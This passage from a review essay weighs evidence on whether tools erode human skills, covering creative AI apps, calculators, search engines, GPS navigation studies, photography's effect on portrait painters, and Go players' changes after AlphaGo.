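The sessions are more informative about which tasks writers would hand over. Writers generally thought Fabula was better at structure than at dialogue. Several would use it early on, to develop ideas or plan a story, and then write the script themselves. They would keep practising dialogue but hand over plotting, which is the more fragile skill if writing skills fade the way flying skills do.

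Fabula might also create practice for beginners. The volunteers who tested the app, many of them novices or amateurs, responded positively when asked whether it had made them more inclined to write stories. Someone who writes a first script because of Fabula gets practice they would otherwise have missed, although people who say they are more inclined to write may not go on to do it.

The experts disagreed about whether to make the app less helpful on purpose. One playwright suggested teachers could hide the parts of the plan that describe characters' psychology and emotions, so students would have to supply these from their own experience. A few others thought students should decide this for themselves.

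### Does making things have to be hard?

*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for leaving some difficulty in creative work. It is a position paper and reports no experiment. It argues that people develop judgement through "friction", the resistance they meet when an idea doesn't work as they expected. Judgement here means a largely unspoken sense of what a piece of work needs, which no rule can supply.

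A designer sketching a layout, for example, draws a line, sees that it doesn't work, tries another and discovers something about the problem. After enough sketches, the designer can tell which lines work and why. If AI supplies a finished layout, the designer skips most of the small decisions that would have taught this.

In the paper, an imaginary AI enthusiast objects that prompting has friction too, because when an image comes out wrong, people have to work out what they wanted and put it into words. An imaginary sceptic replies that this may teach them more about managing the AI than about design, and that they are thinking in words instead of lines and shapes. Both could be right, since describing a picture and drawing one are different skills.

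Saharan and colleagues cite a study in which people were less creative when they revised an AI's draft than when they did the writing themselves, unless they worked with the AI as a co-creator. But the finding is about the quality of work people did with AI, so it doesn't show that their judgement had weakened.

In the experiments on cover letters, people learned more with less effort, which counts against any general claim that people learn through struggle. Older tools have made creative work easier too. A photographer with a digital camera doesn't have to wait for film to develop, so they can learn from a bad shot while there is still time to take another.

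Whether a tool weakens creative ability probably depends on which difficulties it removes. Photographers learned a lot about composition from choosing where to stand, but little from waiting for film to be developed. Saharan and colleagues leave open which parts of a work people need to struggle through. Varanasi and colleagues suggest adding small obstacles, such as having a chatbot ask writers whether they want to make its suggested corrections themselves. Their survey did not test whether this would help, and a writer with a deadline might ask the chatbot to make the corrections.

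## Calculators, search engines and satellite navigation

Most studies of AI and creative work have lasted three months or less, so they provide little evidence about whether creative ability declines slowly. People have used calculators, search engines and satellite navigation for decades, and Gupta and Shabista base their hypothesis about creative erosion largely on how these tools affected other abilities. But the research is less alarming than they suggest. Most pupils who used calculators could still do arithmetic without them. The best-known experiments on search engines did not test whether people had lost an ability, and the evidence that satellite navigation weakens people's spatial memory is suggestive but limited.

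With each tool, we need to know what people handed over, whether they went on practising unaided, and what researchers measured afterwards.

### Arithmetic with and without a calculator

A calculator works out the answer to a sum, but the person using it still has to decide which sum to do. A child sharing 47 sweets among four friends must first see that this is a division problem. Pupils in these studies typically used calculators alongside ordinary maths lessons, so they kept practising on paper.

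Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in schools in 1986, and Aimee Ellington pooled 54 mostly later ones in 2003. The *EEF Maths Evidence Review*, written for English schools, sets out both sets of results. These are the average effects of using calculators in lessons on pupils' calculation skills, in standard deviations:

| Test | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
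| No calculators allowed | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculators allowed | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The first row shows a slight gain in unassisted performance in one analysis and practically no change in the other. Both analyses also found gains of about 0.2 in problem-solving.

In one group, Grade 4 pupils in the US, aged nine or ten, those who had used calculators did score lower when tested without them, by 0.15 standard deviations. In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, the dissertation behind the 1986 article, Hembree (1984) concluded that sustained calculator use in that grade appears to damage basic skills. The estimate comes from only seven studies, and a researcher who checks many grades and ability levels may find a loss in one of them by chance. But in international tests in 2007, pupils in Year 5, the English equivalent of Grade 4, also did worse in countries that let them use calculators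 freely than in countries that restricted or banned them. In Year 9, pupils with free use did better than those in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so these results only weakly support Hembree's conclusion.

Nine-year-olds are often still learning to multiply and divide large numbers on paper, and a calculator could replace some of the practice they need. Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes an experiment that is consistent with this explanation. Psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson, who ran it with Alexander Kmicikewycz, concluded that children should first learn to work out answers on their own, and that calculators are fine after that, even for basic multiplication facts.

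*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), an earlier version of Ellington's 2003 analysis, found that no group got worse. Low-ability pupils who had used calculators got better at working on paper. Calculators neither helped nor hindered the calculation skills of high-ability pupils, or of average pupils up to Grade 8. However, 22 of the 54 studies in the 2003 analysis were about graphing calculators, which are not much use for learning to multiply.

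The Hechinger Report's *Do calculators add up* quotes a more cautious view from a US government panel on mathematics teaching. The panel warned in 2008 that pupils will be less fluent to the degree that calculators stop calculation from becoming automatic. This warning is almost true by definition, and it gives no indication of how often calculators have that effect.

### Calculators over the years

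Most of the studies that Ellington pooled tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended. Too few tested them again later to show whether their skills lasted. Gupta and Shabista conclude that short studies of calculators often missed harm that appeared only after years of use. They cite research in which pupils who relied heavily on calculators were less fluent at mental arithmetic than pupils who practised it regularly. But pupils who find mental arithmetic hard have more reason to use a calculator, so the calculators may not have caused the difference.

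An English project, Calculator-Aware Number, gives better evidence about long-term use and suggests the opposite. Its pupils had calculators throughout primary school. In a follow-up study, they understood arithmetic better and were more fluent than pupils from other schools. They also used calculators less often and did more arithmetic in their heads.

The calculators may not explain the pupils' good results, because the project's teachers also taught mental methods from an early age, such as splitting 38 + 27 into 30 + 20 and 8 + 7. The teachers also expected pupils to decide for themselves when a calculator was worth using. So children can have a tool for years and still become good at working without it, if someone makes sure they practise.

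The high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse without it, unlike most pupils who used calculators. One likely reason is that the chatbot could choose the method as well as do the arithmetic, and the students were supposed to be learning the method.

All of this research is about pupils who were still learning, so it tests for never-skilling. It doesn't show whether an accountant who learned long division at school would lose the skill after using a calculator for thirty years.

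### Facts that a computer will keep

Search engines let people look up facts instead of remembering them. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reports four experiments on how this affects memory. In one, people typed trivia into a computer, and those who believed it would erase their entries later remembered more than those who believed it would save them. In another, the computer saved each statement in a named folder, and people were better at remembering the folder than the statement.

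Another experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants tried to answer difficult trivia questions, then named the colours in which words appeared. They were slower with computer-related words, such as *Google*, which suggested that computers were already on their minds.

This last result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed attempt by Camerer and colleagues, who repeated the colour-naming experiment in 2018 as part of a large replication project. The difference was in the same direction as before but not significant (p = 0.26), and adding more participants made the evidence weaker still (p = 0.45). A later replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, also found no conclusive evidence for the effect.

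These failures do not count against the findings on memory, which came from different experiments. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* calls the "Google effect" on memory well documented. But the review searched for papers on harm and did not assess their quality, so it doesn't show how often researchers have looked for the effect and found nothing.

Even if the memory findings are reliable, they don't show that anyone's memory has got worse. People may have made less effort to remember things they expected to be able to look up, which is a simpler explanation than the "fundamental reorganization of memory architecture" that Gupta and Shabista describe. The participants who expected the computer to erase the trivia remembered more of it, though they had presumably used search engines for years too.

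To look for a lasting loss, researchers would have to give heavy and light users of search engines the same facts to learn, tell everyone they could not look the facts up later, and compare how much each group remembered. Ideally, they would also have tested the same people years earlier.

Looking facts up instead of remembering them could still affect creative work, even if it doesn't weaken memory itself. A novelist can look up how a lighthouse works, but has to remember something about lighthouses to notice that one resembles the narrator's father. Someone who remembers fewer facts may make fewer such connections, but none of these experiments tested this.

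### Montreal drivers in a virtual maze

Satellite navigation takes over choosing a route and keeping track of where you are, much like the flight management computer that the airline pilots had to do without. Gupta and Shabista consider satellite navigation the closest parallel to creative AI. Their main evidence is *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), a study of 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. The researchers asked each person how many hours they had used GPS in their lifetime, and tested them in two virtual mazes without it.

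In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. People saw two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one led to an object. They could learn where the path lay among the landmarks ("a bit to the right of the pyramids") or learn a fixed response ("when I see the pyramids, go left"). The researchers then paired each path with its other neighbour. The object might now be in the right-hand path, so people who had learned to go left would choose the wrong path, while those who had learned the layout could still find the object. In the other maze, people also drew a map afterwards and described the landmarks they noticed.

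Drivers with more GPS experience did slightly worse on several measures:

| Measure | Correlation with lifetime GPS hours |
|---|---|
| First test with the new pairs | −0.22 |
| Second test with the new pairs | −0.08 |
| Map drawing | −0.22 |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 |

A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot counted three of these four results as significant, but they used one-tailed intervals, which test only whether GPS users do worse. With 50 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.28 to be significant in an ordinary two-tailed test, and none of the four is that strong.

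### Thirteen people three years later

The follow-up is more relevant to skill decay because it tested the same people twice. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned it, and many of the original participants had moved away or could not be reached. Only 13 came back, on average just over three years after the first test.

Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had the least favourable changes in score on some tests. The correlation between hours of GPS use and change in score was −0.68 on the second test with the new pairs and −0.52 on map drawing. These correlations are strong, but 13 people are too few to estimate them well. The interval for the first runs from −0.91, which is nearly perfect, to −0.10, which is trivial.

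The two parts of the study also found the link on different tests. In the full group, people with more GPS experience tended to score lower on the first test with the new pairs, but GPS experience had almost no link with scores on the second. In the follow-up, the strong link was with the second test, and the correlation with the first was 0.05. Dahmani and Bohbot point out that the second test also measures whether people learn from their mistakes, but that doesn't explain why the link with the first test disappeared, which could easily be due to chance.

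A negative correlation could also arise if light users improved on their second visit while heavy users stayed the same. All 13 had used GPS during those years, so there was no comparison with people who hadn't.

People with poor spatial memory might also use GPS more because they need it. Dahmani and Bohbot think this is unlikely, because people who used GPS for more hours did not rate their sense of direction lower. But in this study, those ratings were a poor guide to ability. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on the tests with new pairs. So someone with a poor memory for places might rely on GPS without realising why.

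Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions and call for a larger study. Their results make it somewhat more likely that years of GPS use weaken spatial memory, but are far from establishing it.

### There were no brain scans

Dahmani and Bohbot used mazes, questionnaires and pencil-and-paper tests, and did not scan anyone's brain. Gupta and Shabista are therefore wrong to cite the study as showing that habitual GPS use is associated with less grey matter in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for spatial memory. Earlier studies had linked performance in these mazes to grey matter in the hippocampus, and Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that long-term GPS use might affect it, but they leave this as a question for future research.

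The mistake matters because Gupta and Shabista go on to say that handing over mental tasks can produce "structural brain changes consistent with neural atrophy". Without the GPS result, their prediction that heavy users of creative AI will have less grey matter has much less support.

Research on London taxi drivers, who had to memorise about 25,000 streets, found that part of the hippocampus was larger in these drivers than in other people, and larger still in those with more years on the job. That fits the idea that practice changes the brain, but it doesn't show that the brain shrinks when ordinary drivers use satellite navigation.

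### The wider evidence on navigation

A meta-analysis of navigation studies found a similar mixture of small negative links and uncertainty. Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18:

| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
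| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The last result comes closest to what most people mean by being able to navigate, but its interval is so wide that GPS users could be considerably better or worse. Miola and colleagues rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

The first row combines two kinds of study. In the experiments, people explored a place with or without GPS, then took a test of what they knew about it. GPS users did worse in two experiments, better on at least one measure in two, and no differently in two. Those who did worse had learned less about one place, but they may be as able as ever to learn the next place without GPS.

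The other five studies asked people how much they used GPS in daily life. All found that heavier users knew less about the environments they were tested on. These studies are more relevant to lasting ability, but poor navigators may choose to use GPS more, which could help explain the result. *How is GPS used?* also notes that people who depend on GPS tend to be more anxious about finding their way and less inclined to explore, and either trait could be a cause as well as a result of GPS use.

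In *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, however, Dolan (2024) describes research in which reliance on GPS was unrelated to how well people found their way.

People don't seem to have stopped navigating unaided, either. In the two studies reported in *How is GPS used?*, 249 people said they used GPS most often to estimate journey times and traffic, and that they used it less in places they knew well. A driver who checks the traffic before taking a familiar route to work still has to remember the route. If GPS has done little harm, that may be partly because people still do much of their own navigating.

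### Did creativity scores fall after 1990?

Gupta and Shabista also point to a decline in creativity itself. In 2011 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim reported that Americans' scores on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people come up with ideas and complete drawings, had fallen since 1990. Gupta and Shabista say that this decline covered the number of ideas people produced, their flexibility and their creative self-efficacy, meaning their confidence in their own creativity. But Torrance scores are based only on people's answers and drawings, so they can't show a fall in self-efficacy.

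Researchers dispute whether the scores fell at all. Baptiste Barbot and Sameh Said-Metwaly challenged Kim's claim in "Is There Really a Creativity Crisis?", a critical review and meta-analysis.

Scores from different decades are hard to compare because originality depends on what other people draw or write. In one Torrance task, people turn circles into pictures. Turning a circle into a compact disc would have been a rare idea in 1980 but a common one by 1998. Scorers who kept using an old list of common answers would give later children too much credit, but updating the list would change the scoring standard. Either way, a change in average scores might not reflect a change in ability.

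Even if the decline were real, we would not know which technology caused it, if any did. Kim compared different people who took the tests in different years, and the children of 2008 differed from those of 1990 in many ways besides the tools they used, including their schools, toys and families. Gupta and Shabista accept that the trend does not establish causation, but point out that it coincided with the spread of digital technology. However, a decline that began around 1990 would have started before most children had internet access and more than thirty years before ChatGPT.

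A comparison group would help. Suppose that half of all children had a home computer in both years, and that average scores fell from 102 to 97 among those children and from 98 to 93 among the rest. The overall average would have fallen from 100 to 95, but because both groups fell by five points, having a computer at home would be an unlikely cause. If scores had fallen only among the children with computers, computers would be a more plausible cause, though those families might have changed in other ways.

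The same problem will arise if creativity scores fall over the next ten years. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar schools that introduce AI in different years. If unaided scores began to fall soon after each school introduced AI, a general trend would be a less likely explanation.

### How far does the comparison hold?

The older tools differ from generative AI in how much of the work they take over:

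| Tool | What the tool does | What the person still does | Is there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Works out the sum | Decides which sum to do | Yes |
| Search engine | Stores and finds facts | Decides what to ask and how to use the answer | Usually |
| Satellite navigation | Chooses the route and tracks position | Chooses the destination and drives | Often |
| Generative AI, asked for a whole story | Chooses the subject, plot and words | Accepts the story or asks for changes | No |

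Gupta and Shabista similarly argue that AI could do more widespread harm than earlier tools because it can help with almost any mental task. This worry is reasonable, but it weakens their argument from history. If AI differs this much from a calculator, the effects of calculators on their users are a poor guide to the effects of AI.

The comparison with older tools works best when people use AI for a narrow part of the work. A poet who asks for words that rhyme with *harbour* is using it much like a calculator and still has to write the poem. Someone who asks for a finished poem skips finding a subject, thinking of several ways to approach it and choosing which to pursue. None of the older tools took over all of these steps, so research on them can't show how much ability people would lose by handing over everything.

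Tasks with correct answers also leave less room for personal judgement. Everyone who divides 47 by 4 should get 11.75, so the answer is just as good from a calculator. Two good poets writing about the same harbour would write different poems, and each would practise making different choices. Even navigation can depend on personal judgement. Dahmani and Bohbot note that Inuit travellers read the wind, snowdrifts and stars, and that the most direct route on a GPS screen may not be safe.

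Schools also kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, so pupils still had to practise. No one requires adult songwriters to write choruses without AI. This is a reason to expect more harm from AI than from calculators, especially among people who create only for work and would gladly skip the difficult parts.

But AI can also teach people more than the older tools could. A cover letter written by AI is an example of how to write one, which is probably why people in the cover-letter experiments learned from it. A calculator that displays 11.75 doesn't show anyone how to divide, and a spoken instruction to turn left doesn't explain how to plan a route.

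## Painting after photography and Go after AlphaGo

Calculators and satellite navigation took over tasks that usually have a correct answer. Cameras and software that plays the board game Go could do work that had demanded both skill and invention. After 1839 a camera could produce a portrait in one sitting, and since 2016 software has played Go better than any person. Many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. Professional Go players kept competing without the software's help, and they now play better than before, at least in the opening.

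### What happened to the miniature painters

In early nineteenth-century America, people who wanted a small portrait to wear or carry went to a miniaturist, who painted it in watercolour on ivory. Miniaturists learned the craft from one another. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, John Wesley Jarvis took on Henry Inman as an apprentice in 1814, and Inman later taught Thomas Seir Cummings.

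The daguerreotype, the first commercially successful kind of photograph, then drew sitters away from painters with its relatively low price (Webb, 2022, *Portraiture*). Photographers made many millions of daguerreotypes in little more than fifteen years (Daniel, 2004, *The Daguerreian Age in France*). Many miniaturists gave up. Some coloured photographs for a living, and others sold both miniatures and daguerreotypes. Incollect's *A Perfect Likeness*, about an exhibition of American folk portraits, reports that most folk portraitists also went out of business.

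The museum calls miniature painting "a lost art", but losing the trade is different from losing the technique. The loss of the trade is well documented. The technique declined because once clients stopped paying for miniatures, painters had little reason to take on apprentices, so fewer young painters learned to work on ivory. This was mostly never-skilling, and it was reversible, since painters in London and New York founded new societies for miniature painting in the 1890s.

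The third was creative ability, and nobody measured whether these artists or the next generation lost any. A miniaturist who switched to colouring photographs still practised choosing tints but drew much less. Freelance writers who now correct an AI's articles are in a similar position. A miniaturist who took up landscapes in oil may have had more room for invention than before.

### Baudelaire's fear

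The poet Charles Baudelaire attacked photography in his review of the Salon of 1859, the official art exhibition in Paris. He was happy for photography to serve science and the arts, for example by recording old manuscripts before they crumbled. But he feared it would corrupt art if it intruded on the imagination, because the public already mistook exact copying for art. He complained that painters increasingly painted what they saw instead of what they dreamed.

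Baudelaire made an early argument that a machine would erode creativity. He thought painters would keep painting but come to value the wrong things, so his argument does not depend on lost practice. It is closer to Ferdman's worry that people who no longer value mastery stop pursuing it.

Over the next fifty years, many of the painters we now most admire moved away from exact copying. This is evidence against Baudelaire's prediction, but it is weaker than it seems, because we remember Monet and Cézanne and have mostly forgotten the portraitists who quit. We therefore can't tell from art history how the average painter's imagination fared.

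### Did photography cause modern painting?

In a popular account, the camera took over recording what things look like, so painters turned to light, feeling and eventually abstraction. If that is right, it is a good example of people finding something new to practise after a machine takes over their old work.

This is partly true. The Impressionists held their first exhibition, in 1874, in the photographer Nadar's former studio, and Edgar Degas took photographs. Early cameras did not record colour, so painters could still offer it.

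But the dates fit badly. John Constable was making loose, rapid studies of clouds in the early 1820s, before anyone could buy a daguerreotype, and the Impressionists' exhibition came 35 years after photography went public. In between, Gustave Courbet became famous for painting ordinary life more realistically, and many successful painters kept painting with a smooth, detailed finish for decades. Photography also spread across the world within a few years, while modern painting developed mainly in Paris, so something more local must have mattered, such as the dealers who sold pictures outside the Salon. Japanese prints and the new metal paint tubes, which made it easier to work outdoors, probably also helped.

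So photography probably contributed to modern painting but was not its only cause. Painters could also respond to the camera by making pictures it could not, such as a blurred orange sunrise in thick brushstrokes. Artists today may not have that option, because an image generator can imitate almost any style they turn to.

### Scoring 5.8 million moves

Go has a much better record than painting of what people could do before and after the machine arrived. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Comparable programs became publicly available the following year.

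Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move they made and after the move KataGo would have chosen:

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

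If KataGo's move would have given a 54% chance of winning and the player's move gave 51%, the player scores 97.

The researchers measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that made its sequence different from every earlier game on record, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first differs at move 9 scores 51, and one that first differs at move 15 scores 45.

Quality had barely changed in 66 years. It rose sharply after 2016, and players also began to depart from recorded games earlier. The researchers' estimates imply the following differences in average quality, compared with ordinary moves before AlphaGo:

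| Type of move | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| New to the record | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Trying something new lowered a Go player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points before AlphaGo and by about 0.1 points afterwards. Players could now test an unusual idea against a program at home before risking it in a tournament, which may explain much of the change.

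The timing alone does not prove that AI was the cause. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study, which compared Go players who had access to the new software with players serving in the Korean army, who did not. The players with access improved significantly, while the soldiers did not. This difference makes a general trend a less likely explanation, although the soldiers may also have had less time for Go.

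### How much had they memorised?

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved just by memorising the programs' openings. When they left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, quality still rose. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games are unique, and for moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice. Human play still became more novel when they added 600,000 moves from games the AI played against itself, dated as if they came before AlphaGo.

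These tests rule out the crudest kind of memorisation but not the kind that serious players do. Someone who had memorised the move another program ranks first would often play a move that KataGo ranked a close second, which would count as independent thinking under the first test. A new whole-board position can also contain familiar corners. Go players learn standard corner patterns, and at eight moves per corner, those patterns could cover 32 moves of a game that nobody has played before.

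A more basic objection, raised in a Go player's blog post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, is that Shin and colleagues analysed only the first 60 moves. The player makes no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60 of a typical tournament game, and considers them less important than the later ones. Professional games average about 215 moves in the records that Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) used for *The dual edges of AI*. In *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026), a Go teacher named Ashe writes that play after move 60 has not improved at all. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), also by Choi's team, likewise found the biggest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the AI's suggestions.

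Memorised and rehearsed openings therefore probably explain a good part of the improvement. Even so, the critics' account weakens the erosion argument. If professionals have studied with a superhuman AI for years and still play the later stages as well as ever, they have not lost the ability to think for themselves once a game goes beyond what they prepared.

### More alike in the corners

Professional Go players' openings became more alike after AI arrived. Choi and colleagues examined the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before 2017, the four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played. The top four's share then jumped to as much as 37%. The new favourite, which had hardly ever appeared before AI, soon made up 18.7% of all patterns.

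The researchers also calculated a concentration index by adding up the squares of each pattern's share. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. The index would be 0.005 if players used 200 patterns equally often (200 × 0.005² = 0.005) and 0.05 if they used 20, so by this measure variety fell by nine-tenths.

The best players converged most on the same patterns. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better able to understand the program's moves without an explanation.

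This is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. Two games can use the same popular corner patterns but combine them in ways no earlier recorded game did. A pattern first played in 2017 can also be overused by 2019.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers more than 118,000 games from 1600 to 2024. Beheim found that variety in opening moves rose sharply in the early twentieth century and fell sharply during the Cold War, and that AI caused only a modest, brief disruption. The recent loss of variety coincided with a change in who played whom, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. However, the analysis centres on the first moves, so it could miss a change in the corner patterns that follow. The change in who played whom also doesn't easily explain a jump that came right after the software's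 release.

Go professionals copied authorities long before they had computers. Beheim describes an eighth move that was growing in popularity until the great player Go Seigen criticised it in 1996. It then vanished from professional play.

Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, thinks Go has lost something important. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he told *MIT Technology Review*, in an article that Fanatical Futurist (2026) reposted. The article adds that more than a third of top players' moves replicate the AI's recommendations. Those moves were not necessarily copied, because good players often find the best move themselves. About 40% of the moves in Shin and colleagues' data, most of which long predate AlphaGo, also matched KataGo's first choice. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep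 rise in agreement since 2017, which is better evidence of copying.

Lee's complaint is also relevant to what counts as creative. If a creative product has to come from its maker's own purposeful action, a player who copies a surprising move from a program has not been creative, even if no human has played it before.

### What players do when preparation runs out

Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less of their time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game, which they can't prepare with a program. Players still have plenty to work out for themselves, and the positions may have become harder.

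Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, 2026) measured how far different parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict which player would end up controlling each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together. They call a board with many strong links "tense", because one move can affect several fights at once.

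Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high. Ordinary improvement doesn't explain the rise, since stronger amateurs play less tense games than beginners. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, and Cerioli and colleagues link it to early programs such as Crazy Stone. That seems unlikely, because programs of that time needed a large head start to beat a professional. AI is a more plausible cause of the later surge, though each four-year average is based on only about 150 games.

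Professionals do not always cope well with this complexity. In games since 2016, they made a serious error on 4.4% of the moves they played while the result was still undecided. They made almost none in the first 40 moves, but the rate approached 15% late in the game. Fatigue and time pressure may be partly to blame. Cerioli and colleagues give no comparable figures for earlier decades, so we can't tell from these errors whether unprepared play has got better or worse.

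### Studying with the machine, competing without it

Clients who wanted a likeness did not mind whether a person or a camera made it, so photography could replace portrait painters. AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol but could not replace him in tournaments, because tournaments are for people. Go fans want to watch people play, and the rules forbid help during a game.

Professionals can therefore use a program for as much of their study as they like, but they still have to play alone. Each game gives them hours of unaided practice and a result they can't dispute, and afterwards they can check their moves against the program's. A player who has let AI do too much of the thinking will probably start to lose.

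Chess players could train against computers decades earlier. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from the period when chess computers were spreading. Access to a computer improved people's results against human opponents, mainly by replacing scarce training partners. The computers were imperfect replacements because they did not make the mistakes that people make.

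Ashe's experience as a teacher suggests that many players may break the rule when nobody enforces it. At an online Go school that started in 2020, students played practice games with no prizes or ratings at stake. Ashe estimates that about half of them used AI in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. Many had set out to play normally, got stuck on an annoying move and glanced at the program on their second screen. They felt they were still in control and still learning. In important online tournaments, by contrast, simple camera checks stopped almost all cheating, even though a determined cheat could have got round them.

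These are one teacher's estimates, and nobody tested whether the students who used AI got worse. Nobody has compared players who had to compete without AI to similar players who didn't, either, so the idea that competition protects skill is a plausible inference. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning online leagues to play with or without cameras for a year, then having everyone play in person.

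### Which creative jobs have something like a tournament?

Some creative work also requires people to perform without help, but this preserves only the abilities that the performance uses:

| Work | What people must do unaided | What AI could do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised theatre or jazz | Invent and perform on the spot | Help them rehearse |
| Stand-up comedy | Deliver the jokes and respond to the audience | Write the jokes |
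| Classical recital | Interpret and play the music | Compose the music |
| Supervised writing exam | Plan and write a short piece | Help them revise beforehand |
| Novels, illustration, advertising copy | Usually nothing | Any part of the work |

A comedian who performs an AI's jokes every night will stay good at timing but may forget how to write a joke. Improvisers practice both performing and inventing whenever they go on stage, because they make up their material there.

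In nineteenth-century Paris, art students competing for the Prix de Rome, a prestigious scholarship, had to work in separate cubicles so that nobody could help them. A writing course could similarly have students write by hand in a locked room. But exams usually end when a course does, whereas Go professionals have to play unaided throughout their careers. Novelists and illustrators could hold unaided contests too, but few clients would care about the results.

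Even with such contests, artists might not fare as well as Go players. Professionals are unusually motivated, and those who lose their motivation drop out of the records. Lee said his reason for playing had vanished. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, a study of professional shogi, or Japanese chess, suggests that AI led players to retire earlier. Players who retire may lose their skill without anyone measuring the loss.

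Go also has a clear winner, so players get feedback much faster than novelists do. KataGo can estimate how good a new move is because the goal of the game is fixed, but a poem may be valuable because it changes what readers want from poetry.
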